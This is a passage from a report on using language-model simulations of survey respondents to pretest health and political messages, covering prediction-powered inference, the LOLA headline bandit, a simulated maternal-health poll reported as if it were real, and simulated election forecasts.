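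This guarantee holds only if the 500 people and the 20,000 profiles come from the same population. If the people come from an online panel and the profiles from the records of older pharmacy patients, the gap between the two averages will reflect age as well as chance. Much of that error cancels when the agency compares two messages, because it uses the same profiles for both, but not if the model predicts that older people will react differently to the pharmacist. The agency can avoid the problem by drawing people and profiles at random from one list, or reduce it by reweighting the samples.

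The agency also has to use the same model, prompt and settings for both sets of predictions, and the model must not have had access to the answers it is predicting. Adding some participants' real answers to the prompt as examples, or training the model on them, would make it more accurate for those 500 people than for everyone else, and the bracket would then understate the model's error.

### How many people the predictions are worth

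Giving the predictions full weight can make the result less precise than using the human answers alone. The usual remedy is a weight λ:

estimate = average human answer + λ × (average prediction for the large sample − average prediction for the same people)

With λ = 1 this is the formula above, and with λ = 0 the agency ignores the model. If the number of extra profiles is very large, the best weight is

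λ = ρ × σ_Y/σ_S

where σ_Y and σ_S are the standard deviations of the human answers and the predictions, and ρ is the correlation between them among people who read the same message. With that weight, the variance of the estimate is

σ_Y² × (1 − ρ²)/n

Without predictions the variance would be σ_Y²/n, so n people with predictions are as informative as n/(1 − ρ²) people without them. The last column below shows the cost of the extra people at $2.50 each.

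| ρ | 500 people are worth | Value of the predictions, per message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 521 | about $50 |
| 0.35 | 570 | $175 |
| 0.5 | 667 | about $420 |
| 0.7 | 980 | $1,200 |

The weight matters most when the predictions are poor. If ρ is 0.2 and the predictions vary as much as the human answers, full weight would raise the variance of the estimate by 60%, and the 500 people would be worth only about 313. With the best weight, 0.2, they would be worth about 521. The agency has to estimate the weight from its own data. This is usually done by choosing the weight using one half of the participants and applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves, so that no one's answers help set the weight applied to them.

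Predictions also cost money. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), van Loon and Kanopka's guide to their software, uses an example price of one cent per prediction. At that price, 20,000 profiles cost $200 per message, which is more than the predictions are worth when ρ is 0.35. But 5,000 profiles would cost $50 and provide 91% of the possible reduction in variance, because with N extra profiles, ρ² in the formula is multiplied by N/(n + N).

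In the guide's example, a budget of $5,000 pays for either 1,000 participants at $5 each or 970 participants and predictions for 7,500 more profiles. The mixed design reduces the standard error from 0.0595 to 0.0431, which would otherwise take about 1,900 participants. But van Loon and Kanopka generated the example's predictions by adding noise to the answers, so the predictions and answers have correlations of about 0.64 and 0.77 in the two conditions. Predictions of real people's answers have been much less accurate.

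Hullman's team reports that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The predictions raised the effective number of human decisions to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%. Krsteski and colleagues applied the method to two large social surveys, using 100 human answers, and raised the effective number of answers by up to 14%. If the formula for averages roughly holds in these studies, both gains correspond to a correlation of about 0.35 between predictions and human answers. At that correlation, even an unlimited supply of predictions would have raised the effective number of decisions in the Broska study only to about 11,400.

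*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports a larger gain. It uses a model's prediction for each participant to adjust for chance differences between groups, much as researchers use age or income. In one setting, the predictions improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more participants would. By the same formula, that gain would require a correlation of almost 0.6.

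The formulas also help in planning an experiment. To detect a 1-point gap between two messages, the agency needs 10,000 people per message without predictions, 9,600 if ρ is 0.2 and 7,500 if it is 0.5. Chen, Guo and Li derive formulas for this calculation in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). An agency that assumes too high a correlation will recruit too few people, so it should estimate ρ in a pilot and plan for a somewhat lower value.

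### Predicting people, not messages

The correlation ρ is calculated across individuals who read the same message. It measures whether the model gives higher predictions to the people who really are more willing to get vaccinated. The correlation of 0.85 in the *Nature* study was across treatment effects, so using it in the formula above would be a mistake. It would make a sample of 500 people appear as precise as one of 1,800.

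A model that predicted the exact average answer to every message, but gave the same prediction for every reader, would rank the ten drafts perfectly. It would add nothing to prediction-powered inference, because its average prediction for the large sample would equal its average prediction for the 500 people, and the two would cancel exactly. A model that predicted who is willing and who is reluctant, but no difference between messages, could be very useful here even though it could not help choose a draft.

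Demographic profiles are unlikely to produce a high ρ, given how poorly Wang's simulated individuals matched the real people they were based on. No model can raise ρ past a certain limit, because people's own answers to the same question vary from one occasion to the next. In *Validating language models as study participants*, a blog post about her team's work, Jessica Hullman gives this limit as a reason to expect modest gains in fields such as psychology, even from very large numbers of simulated answers.

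Asking people how willing they already are to get vaccinated would raise ρ considerably, but the agency can get that benefit without a language model by putting the starting answer into an ordinary regression. If starting and final answers have a correlation of 0.8, the regression alone makes an estimate from 500 people about as precise as an unadjusted estimate from 1,390. A language model's predictions then help only as far as they explain the remaining differences. They are more likely to do so when participants have written something in their own words, such as why they skipped last year's vaccine, because an ordinary regression can't take text as input.

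The agency could also combine the two methods. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* suggests correcting the predictions with past experiments, then running a pilot on people who read the new message and adding the average remaining error to the estimate. The pilot removes the bias that arises if the old correction doesn't suit the new message. The paper recommends a larger pilot when a wrong decision would have serious consequences or when the message is unlike earlier ones.

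Hullman and colleagues object that measuring a model's error takes a fair number of human answers, which may be enough by themselves. Testing all ten drafts on 500 people each costs $12,500. With a correlation of 0.35, predictions would add the equivalent of about 700 more people, worth $1,750, and would rarely change which draft comes out ahead. The extra precision matters more when participants are expensive, as doctors are, or when a small error could affect millions of patients. But prediction-powered inference still requires people to read every draft, so it can't help an agency with money to test only three drafts choose which seven to leave out.

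## Using simulation to choose which messages people should test

An agency that can afford to test only three of its ten drafts has to reject the other seven without human evidence. A simulated audience can help it choose which three to test, while the final choice still rests on evidence from people. Spotify's researchers advise against substituting simulated outcomes for human ones, but they accept using predictions to filter out weak ideas before an experiment, provided the organisation has plenty of past results and the new ideas resemble the old ones.

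Screening therefore requires less accuracy than measurement. If the agency would otherwise choose drafts at random, a model whose ranking is unrelated to the real effects does no worse. The model does harm if it ranks the least effective kind of message highest, or if the agency uses it in place of a better method, such as its own staff's forecasts.

### What the top-ranked draft gains

Suppose first that the agency skips the human test and sends out the draft with the highest predicted effect. Compared with picking a draft at random, it gains on average about

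r × σ × e(k)

where r is the correlation between predicted and true effects among drafts on this topic, σ is the standard deviation of the true effects, and k is the number of drafts. The last term, e(k), is the expected maximum of k random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.85 for three drafts, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

The highest of ten predictions is typically 1.54 standard deviations above the average prediction. The true effect of that message is, on average, only 1.54 × r standard deviations above the mean, where r is the correlation between predicted and true effects. If true effects have a standard deviation (σ) of 1 point and r is 0.4, choosing the message with the highest prediction gains about 0.6 points over choosing at random, compared with 1.54 points for perfect predictions. With the CVS scientists' correlation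 of 0.24, the gain would be 0.37 points. Doubling every predicted effect would not change the gain, because the messages would stay in the same order.

The gain shrinks when the drafts are nearly equally effective. Hewitt and colleagues estimated the standard deviation between advertisements in the 2020 presidential race at 0.3 points, so the same model would gain a campaign about 0.18 points, which is still a fifth or more of the average advertisement's effect of 0.8. At CVS, the best and worst of eight sets of texts differed by a quarter of a percentage point, so the standard deviation was probably below 0.1. There, a model with an r of 0.4 would have raised booster uptake by roughly 0.05 percentage points, or 500 extra boosters per million patients.

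The formula assumes that predicted and true effects are jointly normal and that the model's errors on different drafts are unrelated. The r must also come from rival messages on one topic. With the *Nature* study's pooled correlation of 0.85, the formula would give a gain of 1.3 points, which the agency has no reason to expect. r and σ should come from the same kind of data, either measured effects in past tests or estimates of the true effects. Sampling error lowers the measured r and raises the measured σ by the same factor, so their product stays correct, but combining a measured σ with an r for true effects would exaggerate the gain.

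Because simulated answers cost little, the agency could also have a language model write ninety more drafts. Choosing from a hundred would, in theory, raise the gain from 0.62 to 1.0 points. But the message with the highest prediction out of a hundred is more likely to have some feature that the model overrates, and the agency's old tests are a poor guide to messages that extreme.

Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, tried this kind of selection on 124 messages about quitting smoking. Each of 301 smokers aged 18 to 30 rated ten of the messages on five-point scales. The team built a digital twin of each person from their characteristics and seven of their ratings, then had it predict the other three. The best twins predicted the exact rating 45–49% of the time, depending on the question,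 while models without the person's earlier ratings did so at most 39% of the time.

The team then picked the 5 to 25 messages with the highest predicted ratings. People had rated these higher than a random selection, and less than half a point below the messages with the highest human ratings. Half a point may be a large share of the possible gain, since most ratings fell in the top three categories. But the human-rated list had an unfair advantage, because the team used the same ratings to choose its messages and to score them. The gap narrowed as the lists grew, but any two selections from the same 124 messages become more alike as they get longer. The ratings measured how helpful a message seemed, and nobody checked whether it helped anyone to quit.

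### How many drafts to keep

The agency can test several of the model's top-ranked drafts on people and send out the winner, rather than rely on the model's first choice. The table shows the expected gain over a random draft when σ is 1 point and r is 0.4, assuming the human test is large enough to identify the best of the drafts tested.

| Drafts tested on people | Chosen at random | Chosen by the model |
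|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 |

Even with a mediocre model, testing the model's top three of the ten drafts gets the agency most of the way to the result it would get if it knew the best draft in advance. The best draft is among those three only slightly more than half of the time, but when it isn't, one of the three is usually fairly good.

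Real tests are smaller than that. Suppose the agency can recruit 3,000 people in addition to a control group, and their answers have a standard deviation of 25. If it shows each of the ten drafts to 300 people and sends out the winner, it gains about 0.88 points, because random variation often makes a weaker draft score highest. If it shows the model's top three to 1,000 people each, it gains about 1.04. Testing three randomly chosen drafts the same way would gain 0.66. With these figures, screening with the model gains more than testing all ten drafts as long as r is above about 0.2.

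### When the best draft never reaches people

These calculations don't hold if the model's errors are correlated, as they are when it overrates one style. In the invented example below, the model predicts twice the real effect for every draft, plus 4 points if the draft names a trusted source.

| Draft | Real effect | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Named source, 1 | 2.0 | 8 |
| Named source, 2 | 1.5 | 7 |
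| Named source, 3 | 1.0 | 6 |
| Practical, 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Practical, 2 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Practical, 3 | 0.5 | 1 |

The agency tests the top three drafts, all with a named source, and people rank them in exactly the model's order. The agency has discarded the best draft untested, even though the pretest looks like a complete success. A statistical correction based on the three tested drafts would not lead the agency to reconsider the discarded one. It would subtract 4 from every prediction and halve the result, which puts the best practical draft at 0.5 points instead of 2.5.

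One remedy is to rank the drafts separately within each style and send the best of each to the human test. In this example, the 2.0 and 2.5 drafts would both go to the test. This helps only with biases the agency already suspects, because the agency has to choose which styles to separate.

### LOLA: predictions that readers can overrule

A prediction can also serve as a starting estimate that researchers gradually revise with human results, so no draft is permanently excluded. In the example with 3,000 people, the agency could test all ten drafts and combine each result with the model's prediction, weighting both by their reliability. Its expected gain would rise from 0.88 to about 0.98 points, nearly as much as with screening.

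Ye and colleagues designed LOLA (LLM-Assisted Online Learning Algorithm) to do this with headlines. It extends a family of methods called bandits, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler has to find the best machine while playing. A standard A/B test divides readers equally among the headlines until it ends, whereas a bandit shifts readers towards the headlines that are doing well as the clicks come in, so fewer readers see the weak ones.

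LOLA starts with the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B's predicted click rate for each headline. It treats this prediction as the result of an imaginary earlier test on m readers. If m is 1,000, a predicted rate of 2% counts as 20 clicks.

Whenever a new reader arrives, LOLA calculates two scores for each headline:

U₁ = c/n + α√(ln t / n)

U₂ = (c + mp)/(n + m) + α√(ln t / (n + m))

Here n is the number of readers who have seen the headline, c is the number of times they clicked it, p is its predicted click rate, t is the number of readers in the whole test so far, and α sets the weight given to uncertainty. U₁ uses only real clicks, while U₂ adds the imaginary ones. Both are upper confidence bounds, which are optimistic estimates that add a margin to the click rate. The margin is wide when few readers have seen the headline and narrows as more see it.

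LOLA takes the lower of each headline's two scores and shows the reader the headline for which that score is highest. It records whether the reader clicks, then repeats the calculation for the next reader.

Suppose the model predicts a rate of 2.0% for headline A and 1.2% for headline B, but readers prefer B. With α at 0.08, the scores might change as follows.

| | Readers | Clicks | U₁ | U₂ | Lower score |
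|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, after 400 readers | 300 | 3 | 2.13% | 2.31% | 2.13% |
| B, after 400 readers | 100 | 2 | 3.96% | 1.86% | 1.86% |
| A, after 1,000 readers | 700 | 7 | 1.79% | 2.10% | 1.79% |
| B, after 1,000 readers | 300 | 6 | 3.21% | 1.97% | 1.97% |

After 400 readers, A still has the higher score because of the prediction, although B has the higher click rate. After 1,000 readers, A's low click rate has brought its score below B's, so the next reader sees B.

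Using the lower score guards against headlines that the model overrates. If LOLA used only U₂, the 20 imaginary clicks would keep A in front for longer. The rule protects a headline less when the model underrates it, because U₂ then keeps its score low, as happened with B. Ye and colleagues accept this because each test has only one best headline that the model could underrate, but several weaker ones that it could overrate.

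Earlier methods of this type required the experimenter to know how accurate the starting information was. Nobody knows that in advance for a language model, so Ye and colleagues chose m and α by trying several values on a tenth of the Upworthy tests, set aside for this purpose. The best values were 1,000 for m and 0.08 for α. When m is 0, LOLA is an ordinary bandit, and when m is infinite, it uses only the model's predictions. A publisher with a better model could raise m.

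The researchers then simulated readers for another fifth of the tests, using each headline's recorded click rate as its true rate. They compared LOLA with an ordinary bandit, with the fine-tuned model alone, and with an A/B test that used the first 20% of readers to choose a winner for the rest. The table shows how many more clicks LOLA got than each of these.

| Readers per headline | Than the A/B test | Than the ordinary bandit | Than the model alone |
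|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.7% | 7.0% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| 400 | 5.8% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.2% | 5.0% |

With 50 readers per headline, LOLA gets too few clicks to learn from, so it does no better than the language model it starts with. As traffic grows, LOLA relies more on clicks and less on the model's predictions, and an ordinary bandit algorithm, which learns from clicks alone, catches up. LOLA is most useful to publishers that have too few readers to test headlines properly or whose articles go stale within a day or two.

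LOLA's lead over the A/B test comes partly from how small the simulated tests were. With 50 readers per headline, the A/B test picked a winner after about ten readers had seen each one, which is close to a random choice at a click rate of 1.5%. Even in the largest simulation, it picked after about 200 readers per headline, while Upworthy's real tests averaged about 3,600, so a publisher with that much traffic should expect a smaller gain. Most of the benefit came from starting with a prediction, and taking the lower of the two scores instead of using U₂ alone made little difference. A version that used only U₂ got slightly more clicks than LOLA with 50 readers per headline and about 0.5% fewer with 1,000.

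The method suits headlines because a click arrives within seconds. If the health agency texts all its patients on one morning, it can't change which drafts it sends based on the results, and it may take a month to learn who got vaccinated. It could send the texts in monthly waves, but it would then need to compare only patients from the same wave to avoid mistaking differences between months for differences between drafts. LOLA also optimizes for whatever outcome it is given, so a publisher worried about clickbait would have to use reading time instead of clicks.

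### A protocol for the agency

The health agency needs a simpler procedure because its outcome is slow to arrive and it has only one round of human testing. Research supports some of the procedure's steps, while others are a matter of judgment.

Before running any prompts, the agency writes down the outcome it cares about, the prompts and models it will use, and how it will turn the results into a decision. It might decide to average each draft's rank across all the set-ups, send the top two to the human test along with one picked at random from the other eight, and keep last year's text unless one of the three beats it. Cummins found that reasonable set-ups can give very different results, which is a good reason to fix the set-up in advance, but the choice of this particular rule is a judgment call.

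The agency then runs the same set-up on its own old messages, using human results that the model has had no access to. It calculates the correlation within each old test and averages the correlations, so that differences between topics don't inflate the result. A precise estimate takes more messages than most agencies would guess. If the correlation is 0.4 across 25 messages from one test, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.69. With 50 messages, it runs from 0.14 to 0.61.

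This step is well justified because models' accuracy varies so much from one topic and outcome to another. Swayable's *AI Spotlight* (2025) argues that a simulation can be validated only by comparing it with a large set of rigorous experiments on people, ideally spanning several years, and that disinterested experts should be able to examine the comparison. The argument is correct, though it also suits Swayable's business, which sells such experiments and has a large archive of them. An agency without past tests can still use simulation for brainstorming, which Swayable considers its most sensible use in marketing. An idea can be useful even if the model can't predict how people will respond to it.

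The agency should compare the model with cheaper methods on the same past messages, such as ranking drafts by their resemblance to the last winner or averaging the guesses of ten colleagues. For a fair comparison, these methods need information about the messages. In the smoking study by Han and colleagues, the conventional programs were given only the participants' characteristics, so beating them is weak evidence that the twins can choose a message. If colleagues do about as well as the model, the agency should average their guesses with the model's predictions, as the *Nature* team did. If that raises r from 0.4 to 0.46, the gain from using the top-ranked of ten drafts rises from 0.62 to 0.71 points.

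One draft is chosen at random to catch the kind of bias that favours named sources. In that example, any of the three practical drafts would have done 2 points better with people than the corrected prediction. One such result could be chance, since the standard error of the difference between two drafts is 1.1 points with 1,000 people each. The same surprise in several rounds would not be. If the model is as good as the agency believes, testing the random draft instead of the third-ranked one lowers the expected gain by less than 0.1 points. Reserving one place in three is a judgment, but the reasoning is the same as in Schultzberg's advice to keep running experiments on a random share of decisions.

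Finally, the agency repeats the run on old messages whenever the model changes. Spotify's researchers warn that a correction may stop working within six months even if the model keeps its name, and Huang and Lee saw accuracy shift between runs one to two months apart. Rerunning 25 old messages on 500 profiles takes 12,500 prompts, plus those for the control conditions, which is few enough that the agency could do this before every campaign. The agency again has to judge how large a drop in accuracy should stop it from screening, though the example with 3,000 people suggests testing all the drafts once r falls below about 0.2.

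### Misuse

The *Nature* team found that language models can pick out effective messages even when those messages are harmful. Bickley concludes that AI systems may need safeguards against ranking such messages or targeting them at particular people, as well as against writing them.

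## When simulated answers took the place of people's

Bickley worries about misuse by people who want to do harm, but simulated answers can also mislead unintentionally, because a percentage from a simulated audience looks the same as one from a survey. In March 2026, the US news website Axios reported that a majority of people trust their doctors and nurses, based on a study that used simulated answers and surveyed no people.

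### The maternal health poll

Heartland Forward, a nonprofit policy group in Arkansas, was launching a campaign to halve the US maternal mortality rate within five years. It commissioned research from Aaru, a New York start-up that simulates people to predict opinions and elections. On 19 March it announced the results in a press release, *New National Research Finds Americans Ready to Act on Maternal Health* (2026), which accompanied a summary of the figures, *Maternal Health Poll* (2026). The summary reports that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious problem, and that physicians and nurses are the messengers that majorities in every audience trust. Overall, 52.6% trust physicians and 52.1% trust nurses.

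The same day, Axios published an interview with Olivia Walton, the founder of Heartland Forward's maternal health centre. It cited Aaru's findings about doctors and nurses but did not mention that they came from a simulation. In a New York Times essay of 6 April, *It's Called Silicon Sampling, and It's Going to Ruin Public Opinion Polling*, Weatherby and Recht (2026) pointed out the omission. The essay mentions an undated editor's note that Axios had by then added to the interview (Axios, *Olivia Walton*, 2026).

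| Document | Date | How it described the work | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartland Forward, press release | 19 March | "New national research", a "poll" | A "simulation-based polling methodology", in a paragraph near the end |
| Heartland Forward, summary | March | A "poll" of "Americans" and "respondents" | That Aaru works by "simulating thousands of individuals", in the last section |
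| Heartland Forward, web page linking to the summary | Undated | "A new national poll" | Nothing |
| Axios interview, original | 19 March | Findings about people's trust | Nothing |
| Axios interview, updated | By 6 April | Findings about people's trust | That Aaru is "an AI simulation research firm" |
| Axios, story on Arkansas | 31 March | What "88% of Americans" recognise | Nothing |

Heartland Forward therefore disclosed the method from the start, and a reporter who read to the end of the press release would have found it. But the same paragraph describes Aaru as "surveying general-population adults", which Aaru had not done. The summary also states that nearly 60% of respondents reported complications in pregnancy or childbirth, either their own or those of someone close to them. A model can try to predict an opinion from a profile, but a simulated person has no pregnancies, friends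 or relatives to report on. The press release presented this figure as the experience of nearly 60% of Americans.

Axios also changed the meaning of the result by writing that people trust "their own" doctors and nurses. The summary is about physicians and nurses as messengers on maternal health, which may be a very different question. When KFF, a US health research organisation, asked real adults about reliable sources of vaccine information, 83% trusted their own doctor or health care provider. Even the updated article presents the finding as a fact about people, and its editor's note doesn't explain that no people took part. Twelve days after the interview, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026) attributed the 88% to the nonprofit, again without mentioning simulation.

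The health agency would want a result like the finding about messengers when deciding whether a doctor should sign its text. But even if people trust doctors, a doctor's name may not improve a message, as in the invented example of Dr Ruiz.

Nobody seems to have put the same questions to people, so it is unclear whether the percentages were wrong. The closest check is a poll of 1,001 registered voters that the same campaign commissioned from KAConsulting in July. According to Axios' *Poll* (2026), at least 80% of them supported 13 of the 15 proposals in the poll. In the simulation, support for the three main policies ranged from 75.7% to 79.2%. The questions and the populations differed, so the July poll neither confirms nor refutes the simulated figures, but it gives no reason to think that Aaru had invented a consensus.

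The July poll also tested a message. Before reading anything, 77% of voters said maternal health needed to improve. After they read some facts, including the number of deaths and how many were preventable, 86% did. The figure rose by 21 points among Republican women and 17 points among Trump voters. Axios describes a before-and-after comparison with no control group, so part of the rise may come from people guessing which answer the pollster wanted. Still, the poll recorded real people's reactions to the message, which the March study could not do.

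### The argument over simulated polls

In its summary, Heartland Forward argues that ordinary polls question a small sample, while Aaru reaches further by simulating thousands of individuals from real demographic and behavioural data. It adds that the method avoids bias, tired respondents and interviewer influence. The claims about tiredness and interviewers are fair, but the claim about bias isn't, given the errors that Pew found for Republicans and Black adults, which simulating more people doesn't remove.

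Aaru's founders claim that its simulations are more accurate than polls. *No people, no problem* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that the company had predicted the result of a Democratic primary in New York to within 371 votes by asking thousands of chatbots which candidate they preferred. *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that in June 2026 co-founder Ned Koh was telling clients "Do not trust us", because he thought they should judge the company by its results.

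That is the right standard, but few of the results are public. One very accurate forecast is weak evidence unless we know how many others the company made. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*, an article on Nate Silver's election-forecasting site, notes that Aaru had Kamala Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin the day before the 2024 presidential election. Donald Trump won all four. Two days earlier, Aaru had given Harris a 50.5% chance of winning nationally. Silver Bulletin's own figure that day was 48.2%, so both forecasts were close to even. A later report by Aaru and the consultancy EY gave two examples in which a simulation came closer than a survey to a real outcome, but it included no predictions made in advance.

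The critics' main objection would stand even if simulations were accurate. Silver Bulletin argues that a poll collects new information, while a simulation only predicts from existing information. If young Black men who voted for Trump begin to change their minds, Silver argues, a campaign can detect the change only by reaching some of them. Weatherby and Recht, quoted at length in Tangermann's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*, also fear that simulated polls will influence public opinion instead of reporting it. In Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns, is similarly concerned that politicians will repeat a model's account of public opinion to the public, who may come to believe it.

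Ben Warner, co-founder of Electric Twin, a British company that sells simulations, told Silver Bulletin that polls and simulations are different tools, and that asking people how they will vote is probably more accurate than predicting it from other data. But he doesn't accept that failures in academic studies discredit the method. Electric Twin averages predictions from several models and prompts, and Warner showed Silver Bulletin a comparison in which this did better than the method in an academic paper. A well-funded system could be better than the ones academics have tested, but outsiders can't tell unless the company lets them check its predictions.

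The objection that a simulation collects no new information is weaker for a private pretest. Nobody in the audience has read the agency's new drafts, so the agency has to rely on a prediction to choose which three to test. The problem is reporting that prediction as what patients said.

### Fourteen Senate races

The November 2026 midterm elections allowed a test on results that no model could have read. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, covers 14 competitive races. For each state, they drew 1,000 profiles from a detailed population model that they had adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then estimated how likely each simulated person was to vote for each candidate. The team fixed its forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them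 with averages of real polls from the same day.

They measured errors in the margin between the two main candidates. An error of 8 points in the margin is an error of about 4 points in each candidate's share. They summarised the 14 errors with the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses more weight.

| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
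| Root mean square error | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error in favour of Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Error remaining after removing that average | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Correct winners, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The third row follows from the first two, because the squared total error is the sum of the squared average error and the squared remainder. Much of the simulation's disadvantage came from a lean towards Republicans across the races. With that lean removed, the simulation was only slightly worse than the polls at predicting how the races differed, and with 14 races, that gap could easily be due to chance.

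The polls were not very accurate that year. Morris (2026) reports in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* that polls in the last three weeks put Democrats about 9 points ahead in the national House vote, when they were on course to win by about 14. Morris mainly blames the pollsters' assumptions about who would turn out. The simulation still did worse than these polls, although it also drew on Pew's surveys of real people.

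Verasight sells surveys of people, so it benefits from this result. Fixing the forecasts in advance makes the test more credible, but the company was testing a simulation it had built itself. It has less reason than Aaru or Electric Twin to perfect a simulation, and the test doesn't show how their systems would have done. By early December, no simulation company appeared to have replied in public. The most persuasive reply would be forecasts published before the next election.

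### Why an election is a different test

A simulation can get the level of support too wrong to forecast an election and still be useful for pretesting messages, provided it gets the differences between them right. Suppose a Democrat leads by 4.0 points among voters who see no advertisement, by 4.8 among those who see advertisement A and by 4.3 among those who see B. A simulation that is always 8 points too favourable to Republicans would predict leads of −4.0, −3.2 and −3.7. It would predict the wrong winner but get the effects of both advertisements, 0.8 and 0.3 points, exactly right.

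A method could also predict an election accurately without being able to compare advertisements. A forecaster who added the national swing to the state's last result might predict the 4-point lead perfectly, but would get the same answer for every advertisement. Aaru's success in the New York primary is therefore not evidence that it can choose a slogan, and Verasight's result doesn't prove that a simulation can't.

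The Senate test offers some clues about where a pretest might go wrong. Compared with the CNN Voter Poll, the simulation usually got the direction of differences between groups right (a correlation of 0.79) but underestimated their size. It was least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. A campaign may care most about these groups because they have no firm loyalty to either party.

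The simulated voters may also have leaned Republican because they stayed too close to the 2024 result while real voters moved away from it. This is an inference, and errors about turnout could produce the same lean. If it is right, the simulated voters changed their views too little over two years of real events. In most survey experiments, though, simulated people change theirs too much after reading a single message, so an agency could not correct one error by studying the other.

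### Simulated focus groups in campaigns

Campaigns can also use simulation in private, where the main danger is that they mislead themselves rather than the public. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for when a political party may replace a focus group with a simulated one. The rules depend first on what the party wants to learn. Novelli and colleagues reject simulation, whatever the stakes, if the party wants to understand how voters form and defend their views in conversation. Simulated participants tend to be too agreeable, drift from their assigned characters and leave out minority views, so they can't reproduce the arguments and silences that make a real group informative.

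If the party wants to compare messages, they accept simulation within limits that depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do and how closely the simulation is tied to data about real voters.

| Use | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Learning how voters form their views | A human focus group, with AI only as an assistant |
| Comparing messages for internal brainstorming | Role-played voters, with or without real data behind them |
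| Informing limited, reversible decisions | A simulation based on real data, preferably with a quick check on people |
| Choosing paid advertisements or whom to target | A simulation corrected by people to decide what to test, then human groups or experiments before release |

In a Karpas interview, Claudio Novelli says some decisions, such as joining an alliance with another party, are too risky to base on a simulated group.

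To show how the rules work, Novelli and colleagues imagine a party with three messages for swing voters. In the simulation, message A does best, B comes second and C attracts little interest. The party takes A and B to three live focus groups, where B gets the strongest response and participants doubt A's credibility for reasons that had not come up in the simulation. The party then simulates an opponent's attacks on B, rewrites it to address questions about cost and tests the new version on another live group before buying advertisements.

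This sequence is sensible, but its first step seems to eliminate message C for good. Although Novelli and colleagues classify that step as low-risk because the results stay inside the party, no later step would reveal it if C was the best message, as with the practical draft that the agency discarded untested. The live groups are also weak evidence for choosing between A and B, because focus groups have no control group. A survey experiment would be a better final test.

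Novelli and colleagues give more useful advice about party politics. They warn that a faction could keep commissioning simulations until one supports its favourite message. This would probably not take long, since Cummins's 66 set-ups ranged from poor to good agreement with people. The remedies Novelli and colleagues propose include documenting how each simulation works and having different teams commission and interpret it. They also expect campaigns under time pressure to default to simulations until few staff remember how to run and interpret a real focus group.

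Novelli and colleagues rule out three uses, no matter how well those uses work: simulating another party's voters to design attacks on that party, designing messages to keep particular groups from voting, and refining disinformation. They acknowledge that these bans, which cover some of the dangers Bickley raised, are not self-enforcing.

### Decisions based on simulation alone

It is hard to find documented cases in which an organisation chose a message purely by simulation and the choice was later tested on people. The Colgate-Palmolive study doesn't qualify, because it compared simulated ratings with surveys the company already had. One reason is secrecy. John Hagner, a Democratic pollster, told Silver Bulletin that if campaigns are using simulated voters, they are "keeping it incredibly quiet".

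Companies that sell simulations say more, but they give few details. According to Key (2026), in the New Statesman article *It’s kind of like magic*, Aaru advertises that its technology is "used to select candidates for office". It describes no candidate whose selection could be compared with real voters' views. Key also reports that Prime Radiant, a British company, is building a tool for a mayoral election that would suggest what canvassers should talk about on each street. James He, a co-founder of Artificial Societies, which sells simulated audiences to businesses, has reservations about any use of them in political campaigns. He thinks politicians should talk to the people they represent.

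Heartland Forward's campaign comes closest to a documented case of simulated answers replacing people's. Walton told Axios that people would respond better to a state-led effort than to a national one, and the simulated findings supported both state leadership and using clinicians as messengers. But Heartland Forward published its state-led plan alongside the findings, so it may have used them to justify a strategy it had already chosen. The July poll, as reported, did not test either choice.

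During the 2024 British general election, Ipsos, a large polling company, drew conclusions from clearly labelled simulated voters. Its five AI personas read campaign material and updated their voting intentions. Ipsos' *Marginal Moments* reports that statements by local candidates had a large impact, while news summaries of the debates had little. Research Live's *What can AI personas tell us about the UK general election?* adds that three of the five personas voted for the candidate who won their constituency, and takes this as a sign that the personas mirrored real voters.

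Three out of five personas picking the winner is very weak evidence. If five personas chose at random between two candidates, at least three would pick the winner half the time. Picking the winner is also the wrong test, because a perfect simulation of someone who voted for the loser should vote for the loser. The finding about local candidates is more relevant to campaigns, but confirming it would take an experiment on voters. Ipsos itself recommends the personas mainly for early creative work.

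Publishers are experimenting too. The British newspaper The Times models simulated focus groups on its human audiences and prefers to call this "synthetic research", according to Digiday's *How The Times is using AI to model synthetic focus groups*.

The lack of reported failures is not reassuring, because nobody learns how a discarded message would have done. Hagner has heard that people running early political experiments could not make simulated voters as racist, sexist or negative as real ones. A campaign might therefore reject an attack advertisement because the simulated answers expressed distaste, even if real voters would not find it distasteful.

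### Rules on labelling and disclosure

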